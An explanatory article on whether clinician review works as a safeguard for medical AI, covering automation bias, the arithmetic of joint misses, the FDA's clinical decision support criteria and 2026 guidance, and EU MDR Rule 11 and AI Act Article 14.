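# Clinician review as a safeguard for medical AI: what the rules require and whether it works

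## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

A clinician is "in the loop" of a medical AI system when a health professional has to consider the system's output on each case before that output affects the patient. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist reads a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and then brings up a copy on which software has marked one small area. The radiologist looks at that area again and recalls the woman for more tests if it seems suspicious. If the mark looks like a false alarm, the radiologist dismisses it and the woman is told that all is well. The software cannot recall anyone itself, and the radiologist can still find a cancer that the software has not marked.

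Many of the rules on medical AI depend on a clinician accepting or dismissing the software's output. The reasoning is that software makes mistakes, and a trained person is meant to catch them before they affect the patient. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described the difficulty to Knowable Magazine, saying the radiologist has to be someone who "accepts every time the AI is right and dismisses every time it's wrong".

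Image readers like the mammogram tool are the most common kind of medical AI. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. Risk alerts use the patient's record. The software combines data such as pulse, temperature and laboratory results into a score for a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a set level. Treatment recommenders propose a drug, a dose or a next test. Language models produce text, such as answers to clinical questions, summaries of long records, and consultation notes drafted from recordings. Regulators use the term clinical decision support (CDS) for software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, and it can cover products of all these kinds.

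How clinicians check the output depends on the type of software. Doctors have decades of practice with simple rule-based warnings, such as those about drug interactions, and can judge them from what they already know. Most software that reads medical images uses neural networks, which typically give no reasons. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Knowable Magazine that a radiologist looking at an unexplained mark wonders, "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". A drafted note may leave out a symptom, and because the text still reads fluently, nothing on the page shows that the symptom is missing.

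### Where the clinician stands

Medicine borrowed the phrase "human in the loop" from other fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise the consequential act; and to machine learning, where human corrections become training data. A radiologist using AI to read a mammogram must both prevent harm and authorise the consequential decision.

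A clinician in the loop can work before, alongside or after the AI. In the first case, a radiologist reads the images and reaches a view before seeing the AI's marks. Until then, this is independent reading, which means reading an image without knowing what the AI or another reader concluded. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the marks from the start. A clinician who works after the AI starts from what it has prepared, such as a draft report to correct or an order to sign.

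The most distant role is supervising many cases. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" when the tool starts an action without prior review and staff check selected actions afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so learns late of harm to any one person.

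Some workflows mix these positions. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the physician-scientist Eric Topol propose a model in which AI clears the normal images and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist, as described in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. The radiologist is in the loop only for the images the AI passes on. For the cleared patients, the software is autonomous AI, meaning that its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case.

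Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, define five levels: information (A0), advice (A1), actions that a clinician confirms (A2), delegated action within set bounds (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). Up to A2, someone must authorise each action for the specific case before it affects the patient. From A3 on, the software can act without that approval. The level applies to a task in its workflow, so one product in the same hospital can be at A2 where it drafts an order for a doctor to sign and at A3 where it places the order itself.

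### Why lawmakers want a clinician there

The clinician knows things about the patient that the software does not take into account. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a program that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is reasonable for most people but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who knows this about the patient can disregard the calculated risk, even though the program calculated it correctly from its assumption.

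Lawmakers also want someone to be accountable for the decision. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) asks for a "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician who reviews all AI outputs and keeps final authority over them before they affect care. It says final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, though it accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently.

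Nobody can test medical AI software on every patient it will be used for. Its performance can drift when it is used for groups of patients absent from its training data, or when medical practice changes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system, given an unfamiliar input, can confidently return a low risk of cancer with no sign that anything is wrong. A clinician looking at the patient may be the only person left who could notice the error.

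A US statutory test for software depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of the software's recommendation. The FDA's guidance on such software is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Some reasons for keeping a human in the loop have little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for that human, including preserving jobs and slowing things down. They suspect that many such humans serve in a "stand-in" role, as proof that somebody has done something about automation. How to judge the safeguard therefore depends on which role the clinician is meant to fill. A name on a form is enough to give the patient someone to hold responsible, but not to catch an error that the AI makes confidently on a faint image.

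### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The term comes from research on pilots in simulated flight, and Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues apply it and its two kinds of error to mammograms in *Computer Aided Detection*. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, as when the software marks harmless tissue and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when it leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist misses it. Errors of omission are usually more serious in screening, though unnecessary recalls lead to anxiety, biopsies and cost.

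Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice. Human-factors researchers call this "disuse", and Rajpurkar, in Radiology Today, calls it "automation neglect". AI systems sometimes make blunders that no radiologist would make, and a radiologist who has seen a few may stop taking the software's marks seriously, even when they are correct. A hospital that warns its staff against trusting the software too much therefore risks leading them to ignore good advice.

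Sensitivity and specificity measure missed cases and false alarms separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who are correctly flagged, whether by a test, a reader or a combination of the two. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who are correctly cleared. Flagging patients more readily raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity.

Because most people in a screening programme are healthy, most of a tool's flags can still be false even when its sensitivity and specificity are high. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9 of the women with cancer and 99 healthy women, so 11 in every 12 flags are false. Of the 892 women it doesn't flag, 891 are healthy. A radiologist working with this tool learns from experience that most flags are false and that unflagged women are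 almost always healthy. Both lessons are accurate, but they are dangerous when a flag is correct or the tool misses a cancer.

### What the check adds, in numbers

For a clinician to be worth having as a check on missed disease, the clinician must catch cases that the AI missed. Among patients who have the disease:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses | AI misses)

The upright bar means "given that". The share of disease that both the AI and the clinician miss equals the AI's miss rate times the clinician's miss rate on the cases the AI missed. Using the clinician's miss rate across all cases instead makes the safeguard look better than it is.

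Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, describes a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of the nodules on a chest scan, while radiologists find 90%. If radiologists missed 10% of the nodules that the tool missed, the two together would overlook 5% × 10%, or one nodule in 200. If radiologists missed 60% of those nodules, the two would overlook six in 200, even though the tool is just as accurate and a radiologist still reads every scan.

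There are two reasons to expect the less favourable sum. The simpler one is that cases that are hard for an algorithm tend to be hard for people too. Each may miss a faint shadow in dense tissue, for example. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as a correction to simple multiplication. When machine and reader look for suspicious features without influencing each other, the share that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the cases one is likely to miss are also those the other is likely to miss. If the machine were strong where people are weak, the covariance would be negative, and the pair would miss fewer features than simple multiplication implies.

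They also work through an invented example with magnitudes they consider realistic. Nine in ten cancers are "easy" and one is "difficult". The tool misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Of the cancers the tool misses, the reader also misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones. Across all cancers, the tool misses 10.4% and the reader, working with the tool, misses 18.9%. Multiplying these two averages suggests that both miss about 2% of cancers, but calculating the rate separately for easy and difficult cancers and then combining them gives 4.8%.

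The rest of the reader's 18.9%, about 14 percentage points, consists of cancers that the tool marked correctly but the reader still missed. The reader probably ignored some of these marks and misjudged others, since a mark shows only where to look and the reader must still decide what is there. Better software cannot prevent these misses unless the reader also responds better to correct marks.

The other reason is that a clinician who has seen the AI's answer no longer judges the case independently. Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways in which the absence of a mark from the tool on a mammogram could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or may notice something ambiguous, be unsure whether to recall the woman, and take the lack of a mark as reassurance. The label on one mammogram tool warned against using it for reassurance in this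 way, but a warning helps only readers who realise they are doing so.

Their subtlest conjecture is that the software may influence readers before they see its output. A reader who knows that the software will check the image next may be slightly more willing to settle doubtful cases as "no recall", expecting a prompt if anything is wrong. If no prompt comes, the decision stands. The reader has looked first, as instructed, and has never reversed a judgment because of the software, but has still been less cautious because of it. Reading the image first still protects independent judgment better than seeing the AI's output first, but the protection may not be complete. The same reasoning applies to double reading, the screening practice in which two readers assess each mammogram, whenever one reader knows what the other concluded.

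A hospital can't learn how well clinician review works by testing the AI and the clinicians separately. It can measure a tool's miss rate by running it silently, logging outputs that no clinician sees, and it can measure how well its radiologists read alone. But someone still has to measure directly how often radiologists miss what the AI missed when its answer is on the screen.

### Present, able, effective

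People who call a system safe because a clinician is in the loop may mean that a clinician is present, that the clinician can review the output, or that the review catches errors.

A clinician's presence is easy to require by rule and document with a signature. But *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* points out that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy procedural requirements while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

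A clinician's ability to check an AI system depends on the conditions of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says the clinician must understand what the system is for and how it fails, have access to the underlying clinical information, have the time and authority to reject the output, and be able to carry on safely when the system is down. A radiologist reading a mammogram has the original image in view, but a doctor reading an AI summary of a very long record may not have time to read the record itself, even with access to it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the human nominally in the loop may also gradually become less equipped to check the system, so its discussion of pathology calls for specialists to maintain their own skill in reading tissue.

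Whether clinician review is effective depends on its results. A radiologist may have the image, the training, ten uninterrupted minutes and full authority to overrule the AI, and still agree with a wrong answer. We can measure how often that happens only from cases in which the AI was wrong and the correct answer later became known.

Suppliers and hospitals often defend AI-written consultation notes by saying that the clinician remains responsible for correcting them. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* objects that formal responsibility is not the same as effective oversight. Confusing the two can hurt the clinician as well as the patient. Crootof and colleagues argue that someone can fairly be held responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Someone who lacks these may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call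 a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had no real means of preventing.

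## When does US law treat the clinician's own review as safeguard enough?

Whether the FDA regulates a piece of medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA authority over medical devices and defines them broadly enough to include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016, Congress narrowed that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the earlier Act. The section excludes some clinical decision support (CDS) software, partly on the ground that a clinician can review the basis of each recommendation and decide independently. The FDA calls the excluded software non-device CDS, and a company can sell it to hospitals without FDA clearance.

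### The four criteria

The Act's text is on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. A software function falls outside the definition of a device only if its developer intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
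3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease; and
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The test applies to each function separately. A hospital's record system may contain a drug-interaction checker that meets all four criteria and an electrocardiogram (ECG) analyser that fails the first. The FDA then regulates only the analyser as a device, though it may consider how the checker affects the analyser.

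Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services withdraw an exemption after finding that use of a function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days before the withdrawal becomes final.

### Why image readers never qualify

Software that analyses a medical image fails Criterion 1, however easily a clinician can review its output. This includes software that marks mammograms, even though a radiologist can look at the marked spot on the original image and so has a better chance to check the software than most clinicians get. Radiology accounts for most of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared, and the question of independent review does not arise for those devices.

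The FDA interprets the criterion broadly in its current guidance, dated January 29, 2026, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in full in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software fails the criterion if it measures a nodule, detects an irregular heartbeat on an ECG or identifies genetic variants from sequencing data. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

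Repeated measurements can count as a "pattern" even when each one alone would not. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits generally don't form a pattern, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings do in one of the FDA's examples. The agency accepts a continuum between the two.

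The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis, provided that it meets the other conditions and the clinician reviews, revises and finalises the draft. If the software analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the FDA will regulate. The clinician has the same job in both cases, so Criterion 1 separates software by the data it uses and doesn't assess the quality of the review.

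### What the clinician should be able to see

Criterion 4 is where the law relies on the clinician. The FDA's guidance on it isn't binding, and developers may choose another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis of the recommendation. The agency recommends that the software or its label give three kinds of information about the product:

- its intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients;
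- the medical information it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general approach (a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or AI, for example), the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. The clinician should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients and whether performance is untested or variable in some groups.

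All of this could go in a manual that the clinician reads once. The FDA's remaining recommendation is that the output for each patient show the relevant facts about that patient and what is unknown, such as a missing, corrupted or unexpected value. The agency says it also helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching details in the record to the criteria in a practice guideline.

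One of the FDA's examples of non-device CDS is a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's diagnosis and test results match their criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record. A kidney specialist can compare the patient with the guidelines and see whether the tool has applied them correctly.

Another tool suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's report. It doesn't analyze the image, and the decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still classes the tool as a device because it fails Criterion 4. The clinician can't tell which information the tool took from the record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites but doesn't give details, such as the mix of sites,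 breast density and ethnicity, that would show whether the results apply to other patients.

This example shows that a large dataset and a trained user are not enough to satisfy the FDA. But the developer could fix every fault in the example by disclosing more. The tool would then fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, even though its recommendations, including the wrong ones, would be the same.

### Urgent decisions and sepsis alarms

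The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information. It also considers how automated the software is.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and points out that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That paper is weak support for a rule about hospitals, but researchers have since described automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms, so the concern doesn't depend on it. The FDA offers no evidence of how much time a clinician needs, or of how much worse review becomes as time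 runs short.

The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices. Its 2026 guidance gives the example of software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. The FDA says such software fails Criterion 3 or 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, including an alarm that supports a time-critical decision. It fails even if it uses only information that would pass Criterion 1, and even if the alert lists every value behind it. The 2022 guidance also classed these alarms as devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA finalised that guidance after scrutiny of a widely used sepsis tool, made by the records company Epic, that a study had found to predict sepsis poorly.

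The guidance is less clear about a sepsis score that is shown in the record without triggering an alarm. A score meant to prompt treatment within hours would probably count as time-critical, but *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by Covington, also a law firm, notes that the FDA has never said when a decision becomes "time critical".

### From lists of options to single answers

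The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces that earlier version under an older date. Most of the 2026 changes concern Criterion 3, which requires software to support or provide "recommendations".

In 2022 the FDA took this to mean that software should offer a list of options. Software did not qualify if it gave a specific diagnosis, treatment or instruction, or a risk score for a particular disease, which the agency counted as a specific output. The FDA again cited automation bias, arguing that users who see one answer rather than several are more likely to accept it without considering other information. A tool that named one chemotherapy drug based on a patient's diagnosis and biopsy was therefore a device, while a tool that listed several drugs could escape regulation.

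Developers had not expected this reading. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's final guidance* (2022) reports that the FDA wrote little about Criterion 3 in its 2017 and 2019 drafts, and that most companies had understood "recommendation" broadly. Ropes & Gray's *Is your clinical decision support software a medical device* (2022) describes how the 2019 draft distinguished software that "drives" a clinician's decision from software that "informs" it, an approach the FDA abandoned in 2022.

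Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements that legally apply (a policy called enforcement discretion). The agency also deleted its statement that risk scores fail, and included several among the products that receive enforcement discretion. Single-answer software legally remains a device under the guidance, although Cooley says it can now be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the result is the same for developers today, but that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

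The FDA explains the limits of this policy with pairs of examples. In each pair below, a small change to the tool brings it back under FDA oversight.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA regulates the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, or adds genetic data with no established relevance |
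| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | Also analyses the patient's PET brain scans |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, such as referral to a surgeon | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
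| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan it | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The two cardiovascular tools can use the same information and show the same reasoning to the same doctor, but they leave the doctor different amounts of time to review the result. A doctor told that a patient has a raised long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, consult a guideline and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide now whether to admit the patient.

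The distinction makes sense for very short and very long time frames, but Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear which time frames in between would need FDA review. A prediction's time frame is also only a rough guide to how long the clinician has to check it. A hospital doctor might have an hour to go through the record after a warning about the next 24 hours, while a long-term risk score may appear during a short appointment, when the doctor has only a minute to look at it.

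Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". The guidance comes closest with an example in which software may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But deciding that the alternatives are improbable is a large part of diagnosis. When the software wrongly rules out the correct diagnosis, the clinician has to think of it unaided. In 2022 the FDA gave this danger as a reason for requiring lists. The 2026 guidance drops the passage about single answers and gives no evidence against it.

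The FDA's January 2026 guidance changed little about the limit on urgent decisions, and urgent tools are still devices. The 2022 version discussed the limit mainly under Criterion 3, but it also stated under Criterion 4 that time-sensitive software could not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA moved the discussion to Criterion 4, along with the passage on automation bias. The January 29 document replaced one issued on January 6 and made only a minor correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions. Some of its examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

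### What the developer has to show

Whether software meets Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends it to enable. A developer can satisfy the FDA's recommendations by supplying the right information, without showing that clinicians read it or that those who do are better at rejecting the software's wrong recommendations. The guidance comes closest to asking for such evidence where it says that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether they meet the criterion. It doesn't specify which cases, or what result would count as a pass.

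A usability test might show only that doctors can find the list of inputs and understand it. To test the safeguard, a developer would have to give clinicians some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they accept. The FDA doesn't ask for that number. It wants the label to include validation results for the algorithm and its recommendations, so a label can give the tool's error rate and omit how often clinicians notice the errors.

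In its guidance, the FDA also largely assumes that working conditions will allow clinicians to review the software's recommendations. In its examples of software that passes, the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendation. The developer can write this expectation into the label, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees. The FDA doesn't accept clinician review as enough when the decision is urgent, but it has no similar exclusion for software whose users are too busy to check it.

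Criterion 4 works best for software that applies published rules. The kidney specialist in the FDA's example can take the patient's test results, open the guideline and reach the recommendation without the software. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables in a way that nobody can repeat by hand. The clinician can still judge how far to trust the model in general by reading about its training data and overall accuracy, but can't tell from this information whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Whether an explanation of the output would help the clinician tell has to be tested by experiment.

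Under the 2022 guidance, developers were to summarise the "logic or methods" of their software. Under the 2026 version, they are to describe its "general approach" at a level of detail that suits the user, and are advised not to overload clinicians with information. In *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the insurer Medmarc expects the change to help developers of machine-learning tools in particular. A shorter explanation may well be more useful to a busy doctor, but the change also allows the software whose reasoning is hardest to check to qualify with a more general account of that reasoning.

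Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the new guidance as a way to promote AI innovation, but the document barely mentions AI except to list it among the approaches a developer might describe. Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria or how the FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians. The FDA (2026) addressed generative AI devices in a separate discussion paper that August.

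The Act requires a more realistic test only when the government is deciding whether a particular kind of software is dangerous enough to lose its exemption. The Secretary must then consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, who will use it and where, and whether the professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review its basis. These questions are about what happens in practice, whereas the exemption itself depends on intention.

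### Has the FDA exempted too little or too much?

The best argument for the exemption is that doctors have always consulted sources that no regulator approved. A doctor can look up a dose in a textbook or follow a guideline from a professional society, and the FDA regulates medical products, not the practice of medicine. Software that shows the guideline beside the patient's test results saves the doctor time and still leaves the decision to the doctor. If every such tool needed clearance, patients might wait longer for improvements, and small developers might never build some of them. This could harm patients, since a missing drug-interaction warning can hurt someone just as a wrong one can.

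Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, applied this reasoning to AI in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. AI built into a medical record can combine many kinds of patient data and produce new clinical insights. Gottlieb worried that treating such tools as devices would hold back one of the technology's most valuable uses.

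The CDS Coalition, whose stakeholders include software developers and patient advocacy organisations (Fox, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*), petitioned the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance. The coalition wanted the FDA to accept that exempt software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency alone should not make software a device. It accused the agency of an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a further petition (McCarty 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Act.

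MedTech Dive reports that other companies, including the Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, found the clearer rules helpful. Bayesian Health makes sepsis detection software, a kind of product that the guidance placed under regulation.

The critics had a good case on single recommendations. Congress's use of the plural "recommendations" is weak evidence that software must offer several options for every patient. When a patient's history points clearly to one diagnosis, a list would have to include implausible ones. The FDA has kept its reading of the law but now largely accepts the critics' position in practice.

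Their case on urgency is weaker. The Act doesn't mention time, but it requires software to enable independent review, and a clinician who has no time to review a recommendation can't do so. The limit therefore fits better under Criterion 4 than it did under Criterion 3. A stronger objection is that some urgent alerts are easy to check. A nurse might confirm in under a minute that a patient's blood pressure has dropped and heart rate has risen, yet the FDA's rule treats that alert the same as an unexplained score from a complex model.

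Other critics think the FDA now exempts too much. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose law firm advises companies on the guidance, agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that the looser requirements make independent safety research more necessary than before. The FDA issued the January 6 revision without seeking public comment beforehand, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. Anyone can comment at any time, but the FDA need not act on comments until it next revises the document.

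### What device status adds

A company that sells a device generally has to register it, follow quality and labelling rules, and report serious malfunctions and injuries. The FDA can act if the device proves unsafe, and it reviews evidence for most AI devices before they reach the market. Meeting these requirements does not prove that a device improves patient outcomes.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Of these, 96.7% came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The paper found reported study details for only 368 of the devices, six of which had a randomised trial. Where the method of data collection was known, more than four in five studies used only data from past cases. Such studies can measure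 how accurately software reads old scans, but they can't show what happened to patients after their doctors began using it.

A later review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for evidence of that kind by searching a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 5, 2025. It could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

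Not every device needs a mortality trial, since software that measures organ size may only need to measure it correctly. The search may also have missed trials in other registries or trials that didn't identify the product clearly, but even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of authorised devices would still lack evidence on patient outcomes. Regulating a previously exempt tool therefore brings outside scrutiny and a duty to report harm, but seldom a test of whether patients benefit.

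Researchers can't easily make even this count for exempt software, because Abulibdeh and colleagues started from the FDA's database of authorised devices, and non-device CDS doesn't need authorisation. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb has since proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The models would be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

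## What do European rules ask of the person who oversees medical AI?

The EU's AI Act sets out what the person overseeing medical AI must be able to understand and do. Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and a proposal before the European Parliament could remove most of them before they take effect. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts medical software by the harm a wrong decision could do to the patient. European law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can check.

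### Rule 11: class by harm

The MDR treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. Rule 11, in the regulation's eighth annex, sets the class of software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes":

- class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health;
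- class IIb if it could cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention;
- class IIa otherwise.

Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if changes in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I. A company can generally declare its own class I software compliant. For software in class IIa or above, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the job) must first assess the company's quality system and technical documentation.

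Rule 11 covers software that provides information that someone will use to make a decision, and in a hospital that person is usually a doctor. The doctor's review therefore doesn't exempt the software from regulation.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, gives examples of how software is classified in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. Software that only stores, transmits or retrieves records is not a medical device. Software that analyses brain images to guide the treatment of acute stroke is class III. Software that diagnoses depression is class IIb. A tool that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, using their history and test results, is class IIa.

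The guidance gives some weight to the clinician's role. It includes a grid, adapted from the work of an international forum of regulators, that classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the software's information. For patients in a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is class III, software that drives the clinician's decisions is class IIb, and software that only informs them is class IIa. Giving the clinician a larger role can therefore lower the class by two steps, but a notified body still has to assess the product.

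If the chemotherapy tool works only from the written record, matches each patient to published guidelines and shows the oncologist how it made the match, a US company could argue that it meets all four criteria for non-device CDS and sell it without FDA review. To sell the same tool in the EU, the company would need a certificate from a notified body.

The EU and the US treat even much simpler software differently. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the trade association Snitem and Philips France, that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The Court was applying the directive that preceded the MDR, but the guidance still relies on the ruling. A US hospital can use a similar checker as non-device CDS.

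Under the EU's approach, regulators don't have to guess how well clinicians will review a tool's output before deciding whether to regulate it. But the approach raises companies' costs, because Rule 11 puts all software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. A company therefore needs a notified body even for a tool that deals with a trivial complaint.

### Article 14, clause by clause

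The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires a third party to assess it. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which sets the risk class of software, therefore largely determines which medical software the oversight duties cover.

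Article 14 is addressed to the provider, usually the company that makes the system. Its first paragraph requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Clinicians are there to catch problems that good data and testing have missed, and their oversight doesn't make poor software acceptable.

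The third paragraph requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, typically a hospital in medicine. For example, a mammogram tool could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, or the provider could use the manual to instruct the hospital to have radiologists record their opinions before they see the marks.

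The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on its output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
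- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Clause (a) might require a radiologist to know that the tool misses more cancers in dense breasts, and to notice when it starts marking far more images than it did last month. Clause (c) might require knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of cancer or is only a position on the company's own scale.

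Clause (b) uses the term "automation bias" and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as most medical AI does. The EU has written automation bias into law, while the FDA discusses it in nonbinding guidance. But the clause requires only that the provider enable the overseer to remain aware of the bias, and a radiologist who is fully aware of it can still be reassured by an image the AI left unmarked.

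The power in clause (d) is easy to build into a mammogram tool, since the radiologist can ignore a mark. It needs more thought when software has already placed an order or moved a patient down a waiting list, because someone has to be able to reverse the effect. Clause (e) matters most for systems that act continuously. A pump that adjusts a drug by algorithm can't switch off if the patient depends on the drug, so its maker has to work out how it can halt safely.

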